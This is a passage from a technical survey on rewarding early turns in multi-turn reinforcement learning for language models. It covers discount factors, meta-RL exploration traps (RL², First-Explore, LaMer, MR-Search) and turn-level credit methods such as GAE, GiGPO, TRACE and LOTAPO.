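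The choice of baseline can add further noise. Baronio and colleagues compared all 64 turns for a task with one another. If every kernel scored 1, a first turn would have a discounted sum of 1.62 and a fourth turn a sum of 1, because no turns follow the fourth. With γ = 0.8, the sums would be 2.95 and 1. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also train a model to write GPU programs. They set γ to 1 and avoid the problem by comparing each turn only with turns at the same position. They also leave each trajectory out of its own baseline. Including it would shrink the update by 6% in a group of 16, and by 25% if only four trajectories reach that turn.

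*TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for training search agents, varied how many later turns counted towards an earlier turn's credit. Accuracy on a research benchmark was 30.0% when no later turns counted, 34.7% and 35.6% when a moderate number did, and 28.9% with the largest number tested. The paper attributes the final drop to noise from later turns that had little to do with the earlier one.

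Ma and colleagues found the reverse when they varied the discount itself. Models trained with γ = 1 did better at all three sizes than models trained with γ = 0.95. The γ = 0.95 models took fewer steps and failed more of the hard tasks. A discount favors shorter trajectories because it shrinks the reward for later success. With γ = 0.95, the first turn gets 63% of the reward for success after 10 turns, but only 23% for success after 30. So a discount that looks mild can be severe in a long trajectory, though it would hardly matter over three or four turns.

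Discounting later success can also help keep a model's first answer accurate. *Progress-SQL* (2026) trains a model to write database queries and revise them after feedback. Without the discount, a late correction earned as much reward as an early one. The model drifted towards long chains of corrections, and its accuracy on a single attempt dropped sharply. *MusaCoder* (2026) warns of the same danger for GPU programs if training rewards only the best turn. A weaker first answer matters to someone who reads only that answer, but not in a loop that always runs for 12 turns.

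Despite these trade-offs, nearly all training frameworks for language models use γ = 1 and researchers rarely try other values, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). One exception is LaMer, a method for agents that attempt the same task several times, which applies a discount between attempts.

A guessing game in *GEM* (2025) shows that a discount doesn't have to discourage exploration. The model has to find a number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. Every first guess has the same 2% chance of being right, so a reward for that guess alone wouldn't favour 25 over 1. Once later success counts, 25 is better because it halves the range. Lower discount factors pushed the model towards fewer turns and towards the halving strategy, which takes about 5.6 turns. In this game, the most informative guess is as likely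 to be right as any other, so rewarding a quick finish also encourages exploration.

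## Does paying for later success make a model explore?

In the number-guessing game, a first guess that halved the range was as likely to be right as any other. Exploration usually sacrifices some immediate reward, and a reward for later success doesn't always make up for the loss. Researchers found the same problem in *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent over sequences of attempts so that it learns to use early attempts to improve later ones. Rewarding later success can fail to make the agent explore if it can't yet use what it discovers.

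### Learning across attempts

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, set out a basic form of the idea. The agent makes several complete attempts, called *episodes*, at one problem, and the whole series is a *trial*. (In a system like Reasoning Cache, a turn plays the part of an episode and a trajectory the part of a trial.) The agent is a recurrent neural network, which has a memory that it updates at every step. It sees its own past actions and rewards, keeps its memory from one episode to the next, and starts with a blank memory on each new problem. If $R_n$ is the reward from episode $n$, training maximises the total over the trial, written here without the discount:

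$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n\Big]$$

The parameters don't change during a trial, so the agent can learn from episode 1 only through its memory.

Duan and colleagues tested this on *bandit* problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network earned 83.5 on average, about the same as the Gittins index (82.8), a method designed for such problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned only 438.9, while the Gittins index earned 463.7. But the same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate its choices, so the network could explore that well, and reinforcement learning had failed to find the strategy.

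They also tried small mazes with a hidden target. In the best training run, the agent took about 52 steps to reach the target in successful first episodes and 39 in second ones, though it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. Exploring didn't require the agent to sacrifice any reward in the first episode, because searching was the only way to earn that reward.

### How a reward for the total can train exploration away

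Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, describe tasks on which training for total reward makes an agent stop exploring altogether. Two conditions have to hold:

- Earning the most in total requires exploratory actions that give up some immediate reward.
- Those actions pay off only if the agent then makes reliable use of what it found.

At the start of training, the agent's parameters are random, so it can't reliably use the information it gets from exploring. Exploring therefore lowers its total reward, and training makes exploration rarer. The agent then has little information to practise on, so it never learns to use any, and exploring never starts to raise its total reward, even with longer training.

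Their simplest example is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. One arm, the safe one, always gives a reward of 0.5. The other nine have mean rewards drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward from each pull varies around the arm's mean. In about 96% of such bandits, at least one of the nine has a higher mean than the safe arm. Always pulling the best arm would give a total reward of about 149 on average, compared with 50 for always pulling the safe arm.

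Trying one unknown arm loses 0.5 reward on average. If the agent then knew that arm's true average and always chose the better of the two arms, it would gain about 0.2 on each later pull and make up the loss after three. An agent that keeps pulling arms at random gains nothing from the information, so it never makes up the loss.

Agents trained with RL² earned 56.1 on average. In four of the five training runs they pulled only the safe arm and earned exactly 50, so the fifth earned about 80. Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, earned 127.7, more than the 123.3 earned by Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm.

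As a control, they cut the safe arm's payout to 0, so trying the other arms no longer meant giving up reward. RL² then earned 117.9, twice as much as before, even though the task offered less reward. Careless tuning is unlikely to explain the earlier, lower score, because they tuned RL² separately for each version and, on the version with the 0.5 arm, trained it for 40 hours, compared with 20 for First-Explore.

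The other two tasks involve movement. In the *treasure rooms*, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid without seeing the eight objects in it, for ten episodes of nine steps each. Each object has a value between −4 and 2, and only a third of the values are positive. A first visit to an object gives a reward of −1 on average. If the agent then returns to the good objects and avoids the bad ones, each later episode adds 1/3 on average, so it needs more than three such episodes for its total reward to be positive. In the *maze*, the agent can see three goals from a distance but can't see which ones are traps. Each goal has a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives −1.

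Norman and Clune ran two more recent methods on these tasks. VariBAD trains the agent to estimate which problem it is facing, and HyperX adds a bonus for reaching new situations and reduces it to zero over training.

| Task | Does exploring cost reward? | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, safe arm pays 0.5 | Yes | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
| Bandit, safe arm pays 0 | No | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – |
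| Treasure rooms, objects worth −4 to 2 | Yes | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth 0 to 2 | No | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Maze | Yes | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the maze, the RL² and VariBAD agents learned to spin on the spot in every run. No agent can average more than 0.64 there, so First-Explore came fairly close to the maximum. The other methods also did poorly when exploring lost less reward. When Norman and Clune made the treasure rooms less punishing, so that slightly more than one return visit made up for the loss from exploring, First-Explore earned 4.4 and none of the other methods earned more than 0.8.

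HyperX's result suggests that a temporary novelty bonus may not fix the problem. The bonus kept the agent moving during training, but as it faded the agent learned to stay still. Ten times as much training gave the same result.

The same problem can occur in the earlier two-turn example, which assumed that turn 2 succeeds 70% of the time after a survey. Suppose the model would reach 70% with practice but manages only 50% when training starts. If the reward is the sum of both verdicts, a survey then averages 0.55 and a direct attempt 0.70. Training makes surveys rarer, even with no discount, so the model misses the practice that would have made them worthwhile.

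### Withholding the early reward

One remedy is to ignore the early rewards. Stadie and colleagues modified RL² in this way and called the result E-RL². The agent still sees everything that happens in the first few episodes, including the rewards, but the software counts those rewards as zero when it computes the update:

$$G_i = \sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^{\,j} r_j m_j, \qquad m_j = 0 \text{ in an exploratory episode and } 1 \text{ otherwise}$$

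With two turns and no discount, this is the shared final reward. The survey now receives 0.50 and the direct attempt 0.40, so training favours the survey from the start.

Stadie and colleagues tested E-RL² in Krazy World, a grid game in which the tile colours and the effects of the controls change from one problem to the next. They found that RL² agents reached a single goal and then stopped exploring. E-RL² had the best final score of the methods they tried, although its results varied most early in training. It also solved many of their mazes, which RL² solved only occasionally.

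Withholding the early reward doesn't always make the model explore. If, at the start of training, turn 2 succeeds only 35% of the time after a survey, the survey gets less reward on average than the direct attempt, even when only the second answer counts. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot cook has no reason to look for ingredients until it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it can find them.

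Their method, DREAM, trains the two skills separately. It requires a label for each training problem, such as a number for each kitchen.

1. A network turns the label into a short code $z$, and an exploitation policy learns to solve the problem with $z$ in view, so it doesn't have to explore. A penalty on the amount of information in $z$ removes details that don't help, such as the colour of the walls.
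2. An exploration policy learns to find out what $z$ contains. It earns a reward for each step that makes $z$ easier to predict from the history $\tau$:

$$r_t = \log q(z \mid \tau_{t+1}) - \log q(z \mid \tau_t) - c$$

Here $q$ is a learned predictor and $c$ is a small penalty for each step. At test time the problem is new and its label is useless, so the predictor estimates $z$ from the exploration and passes the estimate to the exploitation policy.

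Liu and colleagues tested DREAM in a grid world where the destinations of coloured buses change from problem to problem. DREAM learned to ride the useful buses first, or to read a map if there was one. E-RL² earned no more than an agent that never explored, even though it lost no reward by exploring.

DREAM would be hard to use for mathematics. Norman and Clune point out that its labels carry no information about problems the agent hasn't yet met in training, which makes the method awkward when every training problem is unique. They also object that E-RL² requires an engineer to fix the number of exploratory episodes in advance, for easy and hard problems alike, and that training must still work out which of those episodes helped.

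### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

First-Explore also separates the two skills, but without labels. It trains an explore policy and an exploit policy, which share all their parameters except those of the final layer. Training on one problem repeats these steps:

1. The explore policy runs an episode, and the software adds it to the history.
2. The exploit policy reads the history and runs one episode for reward. The software leaves this episode out of the history.
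3. If the exploit episode does at least as well as the best one so far on that problem, the exploit policy learns to imitate it.
4. If it does strictly better, the explore policy also learns to imitate the explore episode that came just before.

The explore policy isn't trained on its own rewards, so it isn't penalized for getting no reward while exploring. After training, the software tests different numbers of explore episodes before switching to exploiting, and keeps the number that gives the highest total reward. In the bandit, the agent got almost no reward for about ten pulls, then its reward rose sharply to near the maximum.

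The control experiments are strong evidence that the trap exists, but weaker evidence that First-Explore avoids it by splitting the policies, because the method also replaces the policy gradient with imitation of good episodes, and it beat RL² by about 10 points even in the bandit without a safe arm.

Norman and Clune admit that their explorer is itself short-sighted. It earns credit only if the next exploit episode improves, so training doesn't reward it for exploring in a way that makes later exploration easier. They give the example of someone who has four days to explore a plain and must start from the centre each morning. Walking outwards in a spiral covers as much new ground on day 1 as any other route, but the walker must then cross old ground on the following days. Exploring one quarter of the plain each day covers just as much on day 1 and much more by the end of day 4.

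Norman and Clune suggest giving the explorer a weighted sum of the rewards from all later exploit episodes. Wu and colleagues' trial had the same weakness, because it rewarded summaries for success only one turn later. The explorer also ignores penalties, which Norman and Clune warn could be dangerous, for example when a robot experiments in a real kitchen.

### LaMer

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied meta-reinforcement learning to language agents with a method called LaMer. The agent, based on Qwen3-4B, gets up to three episodes at a task, and a success ends the trial. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and starts again from the same initial state, with its earlier attempts and reflections in view. Counting episodes from 0 to $N-1$, the return for the action at step $t$ of episode $n$ is

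$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from step $t$ to the end of that episode and $g_0^{(m)}$ is the reward for the whole of a later one. The reflections also earn credit from the episodes that follow them. This is a discounted future reward, with the discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ applied between episodes and set to 0.6 by default.

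Ending the trial at the first success prevents a correct answer from earning a second reward in the next episode, so the sum gives the same result as the maximum did for the two-turn example. With a discount of 0.6, a survey earns 0.44 and a direct attempt earns 0.36. LaMer's default would therefore favour the survey, provided that the model can already use what the survey finds.

Jiang and colleagues tested LaMer on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), MineSweeper and WebShop (a simulated online shop). For each task, a LaMer update used eight trials of up to three episodes, while an ordinary reinforcement learning update used 24 separate episodes. The best ordinary method was GiGPO, a GRPO-like algorithm for tasks with many steps, which LaMer also used for its updates. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent solved.

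| Task | GiGPO, one attempt | GiGPO, three attempts | GiGPO, three attempts with memory | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 42.4 | **55.9** |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | **74.4** |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 67.8 | **89.1** |

In the main comparison, the GiGPO agent made its three attempts without any memory of the earlier ones, so it couldn't learn from its failures. An appendix repeats the test with the earlier attempts and reflections in view, which narrows LaMer's lead from 19.3 points to 14.0 on MineSweeper and from 11.8 to 8.0 on Sokoban. The comparison is still uneven because the GiGPO agent wasn't trained with this kind of memory. The missing control is LaMer's procedure with the discount set to zero, which would keep the training with memory but remove the reward for later success.

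On MineSweeper, LaMer is 7.9 points behind after one attempt and far ahead after three, as one would expect from an agent that accepts more early failures in exchange for information. But when Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, LaMer was ahead on the first attempt, at 47.7% against 39.1%, and reached 65.6% after three. Sokoban is also an odd test of exploration, since the whole board is visible from the start.

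The LaMer paper measures exploration by how much an agent's attempts at the same task differ. The untrained model's attempts varied most, those of agents trained with ordinary RL varied least, and LaMer's fell in between. This measures random variety and doesn't show whether the agent was trying to gather information in any single attempt. One of the paper's example reflections, from MineSweeper, contradicts itself by recommending a cell because no revealed cell is next to it and then reasoning from a revealed number beside it.

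The best discount factor was 0.6 on Sokoban and WebShop and about 0.9 on MineSweeper. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that longer-range exploration helps more in MineSweeper. But WebShop also hides information, and the higher value didn't help there.

With only its reflections on earlier episodes in view, the agent reached 80.5% on MineSweeper and 92.8% on WebShop, better than when it also saw the attempts themselves. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the shorter notes give clearer guidance, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that summaries work better than full traces. LaMer's main drawback is training time. Episodes in a trial have to run one after another, and training took about twice as long as ordinary reinforcement learning.

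LaMer did less well in a later comparison. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reran it with the same base model, but with the model's longer "thinking" mode switched on. LaMer beat GiGPO on two of five tasks and lost on the other three, including Sokoban (68.8% against 71.9%) and WebShop (70.3% against 79.7%). MAGE's own method rewards each episode for its improvement on the one before. Without a discount, these improvements add up to the final episode's reward, so early failures don't lower the total. With MAGE's discount of 0.6, the first episode's result still affects the total. The MAGE agent improved from 40.6% on its first attempt at Sokoban to 77.3% later on, and from 66.4% to 100% on WebShop.

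### Changing only the discount

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran the control that LaMer lacks in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*. Their agent, MR-Search, answers questions by searching Wikipedia. After each answer, it reflects and tries again without being told whether the answer was right. MR-Search resembles Reasoning Cache more closely than LaMer does, because every episode ends in an answer that the software can score during training, and the model doesn't learn whether its answers are right at test time.

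By default, each episode's advantage includes the advantages of all later episodes, with a discount factor of 1. Setting the factor to 0, which creates a per-trace outcome reward, lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven question sets from 46.0% to 43.8%. Accuracy fell on every set, by 0.9 to 2.8 points. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on single episodes scored 43.5%, so removing the reward for later episodes eliminated nearly all the benefit of training over several episodes.

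Nothing else differs between the two versions, so this is a much cleaner test of a short-sighted reward than the comparisons on GPU programs or Python tasks. It doesn't show that the far-sighted agent explored more. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a wrong episode can still contain useful information, but they measured the accuracy of the answers, not what the early episodes contributed. MR-Search used the search engine more often than the single-episode agent, though it also had more episodes to search in.

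They also tried the E-RL² approach, with no reward for the first two episodes and the usual reward for the last two. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a set of questions that need long searches, but fell from an average of 46.0% to 44.2% on the other seven sets. A plausible explanation is that early rewards hinder the model on questions that need a lot of groundwork but provide useful guidance on the rest. A gain of 1.9 points on one set of questions is weak evidence for this, though its direction agrees with the theory.

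### Can a pretrained model avoid the trap?

Norman and Clune's agents started with random parameters, whereas a pretrained language model can already make some use of notes from an earlier attempt to do better. The Reasoning Cache loop helped even a model that hadn't been trained to use it. Exploration could therefore improve later attempts from the start of training, so the trap ought to be weaker for language models. This is an inference, since none of these papers repeats the safe-arm experiment with a pretrained model.

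The reward determines how often the model must already succeed after a survey before training favours surveys. In the two-turn example, turn 2 must succeed after a survey at least 65% of the time if the reward adds up both verdicts, 57% under LaMer's rule with a discount of 0.6, and 40% if only the second answer counts. A model that starts at 50% would learn to survey if only the second answer counts, and would learn not to under the other two rules.

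LaMer's success is less reassuring than it looks, because the model had almost no immediate reward to give up. Before training, it solved 6.8% of Sokoban puzzles, 4.5% of MineSweeper boards and 1.4% of WebShop tasks on its first attempt, so the first of Norman and Clune's conditions barely applied. The untrained model also gained little from its own reflections. Its MineSweeper score rose from 5.5% after one attempt to 9.8% after three when it was prompted to reflect, and from 4.5% to 8.6% when it simply tried again.

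The agent therefore seems to have learned during training to use its earlier attempts, possibly before its quick attempts became good enough to compete with exploration. In a mathematics model that already gets 40% of its first answers right, quick attempts would compete with exploration from the start of training.

A pretrained model may also hardly ever produce a survey for training to reinforce. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on language agents mostly refines what the base model already does. It proposes having the model write down a strategy before it acts, because varied strategies lead to more varied behaviour than random changes to single actions. Agents trained this way learned tasks that the base model had failed after many attempts. The method changes what the model tries during training but doesn't address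 how to credit early turns, so an engineer could combine it with a far-sighted reward.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) tests more directly whether language agents learn to explore first. It compares agents trained with GRPO on the task alone with agents also rewarded for exploring, and gives both a penalty-free exploration phase before the task begins. The agents rewarded for exploring improved consistently, while those trained on the task alone mostly gained little from the phase or did worse. Pretraining plus an ordinary task reward was evidently not enough to teach agents to use the phase. However, the extra reward was for exploration itself, so the result doesn't show whether rewarding later success would have taught the same skill.

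A direct test of the trap would need problems on which a quick answer is often right and a survey helps only if the next turn uses it well. Researchers could take several pretrained models that differ in how well they use summaries, train them on these problems, and reward the sum of all the turns. If surveys disappeared in the models that started below the threshold and became more common in those that started above it, the trap would apply to language models too, and models would need to practice reading summaries before being rewarded for writing them.

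## How can the contribution of one early turn be measured?

A shared final reward can reward an exploratory turn for later success, but it gives every other turn in the trajectory the same amount. If the model finds the three candidates in turn 1 of Mark's problem but then makes an arithmetic slip in turn 3, turn 1 gets nothing. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, object that uniform rewards do not distinguish which steps contributed to success or failure. A more precise rule would credit each turn with the change it made to the chance of success, but that change is difficult to estimate.

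### How much noise do routine turns add?

Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, work out how much harm the lack of precision does. They call a turn *routine* if every action the model might take there leads to the same distribution of final rewards, and *critical* otherwise. For a model that repairs software, choosing which file to patch is critical, while choosing between running the whole test suite and running only the failing test is usually routine. The *decision density*, ρ, is the expected share of turns that are critical.

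Credit for routine turns cancels out on average, as it does for idle ones, but it leaves noise in a finite sample. The variance of that noise grows with the number of routine turns, while the useful part of the update stays the same size. A rule based on each turn's true contribution would give routine turns zero credit and avoid this noise. Pernot and Retault prove that, under certain assumptions, such a rule improves on the signal-to-noise ratio of a shared reward by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$.

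They tested the prediction in a game called Diluted Doors, where a small model has to pick the right door at a few critical turns. Between these are any number of routine turns, where all choices are equivalent. Without routine turns, exact turn-level credit had 2.3 times the signal-to-noise ratio of a shared reward. With 50 routine turns for every critical one, it had 17.4 times the ratio of a shared reward. The advantage therefore grew 7.6-fold, close to the predicted $\sqrt{51} \approx 7.1$.

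The effect on training was much smaller. With 50 routine turns per critical one, training with the shared reward took about 2.1 times as many steps to reach the same performance as training with turn-level credit. That figure overstates the advantage of turn-level credit, because it leaves out the extra games that Pernot and Retault ran to estimate the value of each position.

Noisy credit estimates also remove much of the benefit. If estimation errors add variance $\sigma^2$ per turn, the factor becomes proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho + \sigma^2}$. With ρ at 1/51, an added variance of 0.1 reduces the factor from 7.1 to 2.9, ignoring constants. Pernot and Retault did not test language-model agents or measure ρ on real tasks.

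Most turns in Reasoning Cache are probably critical, since each is a complete attempt and the many ways to use 16,000 tokens are not equally good. Turns after the model has settled on an answer are the exception. If it finds the answer in turn 3 and never abandons it, turns 4 to 12 are routine, so ρ is 1/4 and the factor is about 2. Training runs only three turns at a time, so dilution should matter less there than for an agent that makes 60 tool calls.

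### Values and temporal-difference errors

Reinforcement learning has older tools for judging a step before its outcome is known. The *value* of a state, $V(s)$, is the average total reward the current model will earn from that state onwards. In Reasoning Cache, the state after turn $t$ consists of the problem and the summary $s_t$. If only the last answer counts, $V(s_t)$ is the probability that the trajectory will end correctly. The per-trace gradient lacks this quantity.

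The *temporal-difference error* compares the value before and after a turn:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

After the last turn there is nothing left to earn, so $V(s_T) = 0$.

In the earlier two-turn example, half of the first turns are surveys and only the second answer is rewarded. Before turn 1, the chance of success is 0.55. A survey raises it to 0.70, and a direct attempt lowers it to 0.40. With γ = 1, the survey's credit is 0 + 0.70 − 0.55 = +0.15, and the direct attempt's is −0.15. The survey's credit is positive even though its own answer is wrong, and it stays the same if turn 2 fails.

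This works only if the value estimates are accurate. *Generalised advantage estimation* lets an engineer choose how far to trust them. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced it while training simulated robots to run and to stand up. It adds the errors of later turns to a turn's own error, with weights that shrink according to a number λ between 0 and 1:

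$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At λ = 0, the estimate is the turn's own temporal-difference error and depends heavily on $V$. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the actual rewards from that turn onward, minus the baseline $V(s_{t-1})$. The table shows the credit for a survey, first with the correct value for its summary and then with a value that is too low.

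| Estimated value after the survey | λ | Credit if turn 2 is right | Credit if turn 2 is wrong | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (correct) | 0 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| 0.70 (correct) | 0.5 | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| 0.70 (correct) | 1 | +0.45 | −0.55 | +0.15 |
| 0.50 (too low) | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.50 (too low) | 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.05 |
| 0.50 (too low) | 1 | +0.45 | −0.55 | +0.15 |

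With accurate values, lowering λ removes noise without adding bias. With the low estimate, training at λ = 0 discourages surveys, while training at λ = 1 still favours them on average but needs many samples to do so reliably. Underestimates are a risk for exploratory turns because a value network trained on few surveys has had little chance to learn their value.

Schulman and colleagues explain that a discount γ below 1 biases the update even if the value estimates are perfect, while a low λ biases it only if they are inaccurate. At γ = 0, the temporal-difference error is just $r_t - V(s_{t-1})$, the per-trace reward minus a learned baseline. Adding a value network to Reasoning Cache would therefore not credit a turn for later rewards unless γ also rose above zero.

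Even perfect value estimates wouldn't remove the trap that Norman and Clune describe, because $V$ measures how well the *current* model will do with a summary. A survey that the model can't yet use well still gets negative credit.

### Sampling continuations from a turn

Training a value network for a language model takes a lot of memory and may not be worth it. *VinePPO* (2024) finds that on reasoning tasks, the value network in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard training method, barely beat chance at ranking candidate steps.

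The proposed replacement feeds a partial solution back to the model, samples several completions and averages their rewards. This is easy with text, because returning to an earlier point only requires supplying the earlier text again. The method consistently outperformed PPO on several sets of mathematical problems. It estimates the value of steps within one solution, but the same procedure would work between turns, by giving the model the same summary several times and counting how often it goes on to succeed. *MURPHY* does something similar with failed programs.

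Comparing a survey with a direct attempt is more reliable with more continuations from each. With one continuation from each, the survey looks better 42% of the time, worse 12% of the time, and tied otherwise. With eight from each, it looks better 84% of the time and worse about 7%.

An ordinary Reasoning Cache step scores 16 traces and takes 19 units of attention computation. Sampling eight one-turn continuations from each scored trace would add 128 units, but would measure only the benefit to the next turn. Measuring later benefits requires longer continuations. In the first stage of training, the scored traces come from turns 1 to 4, so running all the continuations to turn 12 would add at least 16 × 8 × 8 = 1,024 units. The total would be close to the 1,152 units for ordinary reinforcement learning on very long responses, which Reasoning Cache was meant to avoid.

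### Rewarding summaries in Reasoning Cache

The trial in which Wu and colleagues rewarded summaries was a cheap version of this. With $K$ new traces from each summary $s_t$, the reward was

$$R(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r\big(x, z_{t+1}^{(k)}\big), \qquad z_{t+1}^{(k)} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s_t)$$

This estimates the summary's value from continuations that stop after one turn. The researchers used the settings from the first stage of their ordinary training. The summary reward gave worse results than the usual objective, both alone and combined with it.

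They blame problems that are too hard to finish in one more turn. Suppose the next trace succeeds 2% of the time after a good summary and 1% of the time after a poor one. With eight traces per summary, all eight fail 85% of the time after the good summary and 92% of the time after the poor one. The reward would hardly distinguish the two summaries, even if the good one usually led to a solution four turns later.

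Noise may also have contributed, since the average of eight verdicts can have a standard error of up to 0.18. But the experiment provides little evidence about exploratory traces, because the reward applied only to the summary. At best, it would have taught the model to take better notes on whatever the trace had found, and it gave the model no reason to conduct a survey. A fairer test would also reward the trace and let the continuations run for several turns.

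### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO, the algorithm behind LaMer's updates, compares actions without generating anything extra. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) observed in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that agents working on the same task often pass through the same state, such as a web page they keep returning to. GiGPO finds these repeated states after the trajectories have finished and groups the actions taken from each one. For every action, it adds up the discounted rewards that followed and compares that sum with the group's average.

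One of their examples comes from WebShop. In one trajectory, the agent opens the second item on a results page, finds that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. In another, it clicks to the next page and fails. The agent takes all three actions from the same results page. If the reward arrives with the correct click and γ is 0.95, the discounted sums are 0.90 for the second item, 1 for the first and 0 for the next page. Subtracting the mean gives +0.27, +0.37 and −0.63.

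The wrong click gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it, and it gets less than the right click only because of the discount. Whether that is fair depends on what the agent learned from the mistake, which GiGPO cannot take into account. The page is the same on both visits, but on the second the agent already knows that one item is wrong. Exploration produced that knowledge, which is in the agent's history but not in the state that GiGPO matches.

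The final credit is the trajectory's usual advantage plus a weighted step-level term, which *State2State* (2026) writes as

$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \omega A^S(a_t)$$

where $A^E$ compares whole trajectories, $A^S$ compares actions from the same state, and ω sets the weight of the second. Compared with GRPO, Feng and colleagues report gains of more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and more than 9% on WebShop. The grouping added less than 0.002% to the training time.

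GiGPO calculates returns to the end of the trajectory, so it can credit an action for a distant result, although the discount shrinks the credit. But it needs repeated states and falls back to GRPO without them. In Reasoning Cache, two free-form summaries will almost never match word for word, so the only state that independent trajectories reliably share is the blank start. There, GiGPO would compare first turns in much the same way as a discounted future reward does.

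### Tracking the probability of the right answer

An informative turn may make the correct answer more predictable before the model can produce it. *TRACE* turns this into a measure of value for search agents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript so far and computes the average log-probability per token of the known correct answer. Let $d_k$ be the negative of that number after call $k$, plus a small constant. It is large when the answer looks unlikely and close to zero when it looks nearly certain. The credit for call $k$ is

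$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_{k-1}}{d_k}$$

Halving the remaining gap earns a credit of log 2, about 0.69, whatever the gap's size. Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore earns 35 times as much as reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0. The total credit depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't increase it by adding pointless calls.

Single-step credit misses delayed effects. For example, a search may return only a list of links, and the probability of the answer may not rise until the agent opens one. TRACE therefore averages each call's credit with those of the next two calls, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. If a search changes nothing and the next call halves the gap, the search receives about 0.23. If the agent opens the useful page three calls after the search, the search gets no credit for it. The search still receives the shared outcome reward, which TRACE keeps in the update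 at a higher weight, but that reward doesn't distinguish it from the other calls. Averaging over too many later calls lowered accuracy.

Scoring the transcripts requires only a pass through the frozen model, without generating new text. The table shows accuracy (%) on BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, and the average accuracy across BrowseComp-Plus and three open-web benchmarks.

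| Training | 4 billion parameters, BrowseComp-Plus | 4 billion, average | 30 billion, BrowseComp-Plus | 30 billion, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | **35.6** | **34.0** | **42.6** | **38.1** |

All the trained models had the same data, tools and final reward. GiGPO scored lower than GRPO at both model sizes, so its success on WebShop evidently doesn't carry over to every task. The form of TRACE's credit also mattered. Rewarding the raw change in log-probability raised the smaller model's score from 30.0% to 32.4%, while using the logarithmic ratio instead raised it to about 35.5%.

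The paper limits its claims to tasks with short, known answers. Mathematics has those, but TRACE may still miss the value of an early turn there. In a search task, the useful document often contains the answer, and a model can read it off. A summary of Mark's problem that lists 576, 729 and 784 contains nothing resembling the answer, 855. The frozen model would have to predict that number without doing the remaining work, so the probability it assigns to 855 might barely change. TRACE measures how ready the model is to answer now, whereas a value function estimates how likely it is to answer correctly in the end. The two can differ greatly for an exploratory turn in mathematics.

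### Removing a turn

Zhu, Wu and Wang (2026), in *LOTAPO*, wait until the agent has finished searching and then ask what would change if one turn were missing. They replace a search and its results with a fixed placeholder, leave everything else in place, and measure how much the log-likelihood of the correct answer falls:

$$\Delta_t = S(y^* \mid c) - S(y^* \mid c_{-t})$$

Here $S$ is the average log-likelihood per token under the current model, $y^*$ is the correct answer, $c$ is the full context before the final answer, and $c_{-t}$ is the same context without turn $t$.

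A turn's credit can change sign when it is measured from the finished trajectory. In one example, the task is to name the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, and a search returns a passage that names him. Comparing the likelihood of the reference answer just before and just after the search gives the search a credit of −1.86, while removing it from the complete trajectory gives +1.56. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as delayed benefit. However, the passage spells the name "Sam-I-Am" and the reference answer is "Sam-I-am", so the difference in capitalization could explain part of the initial drop.

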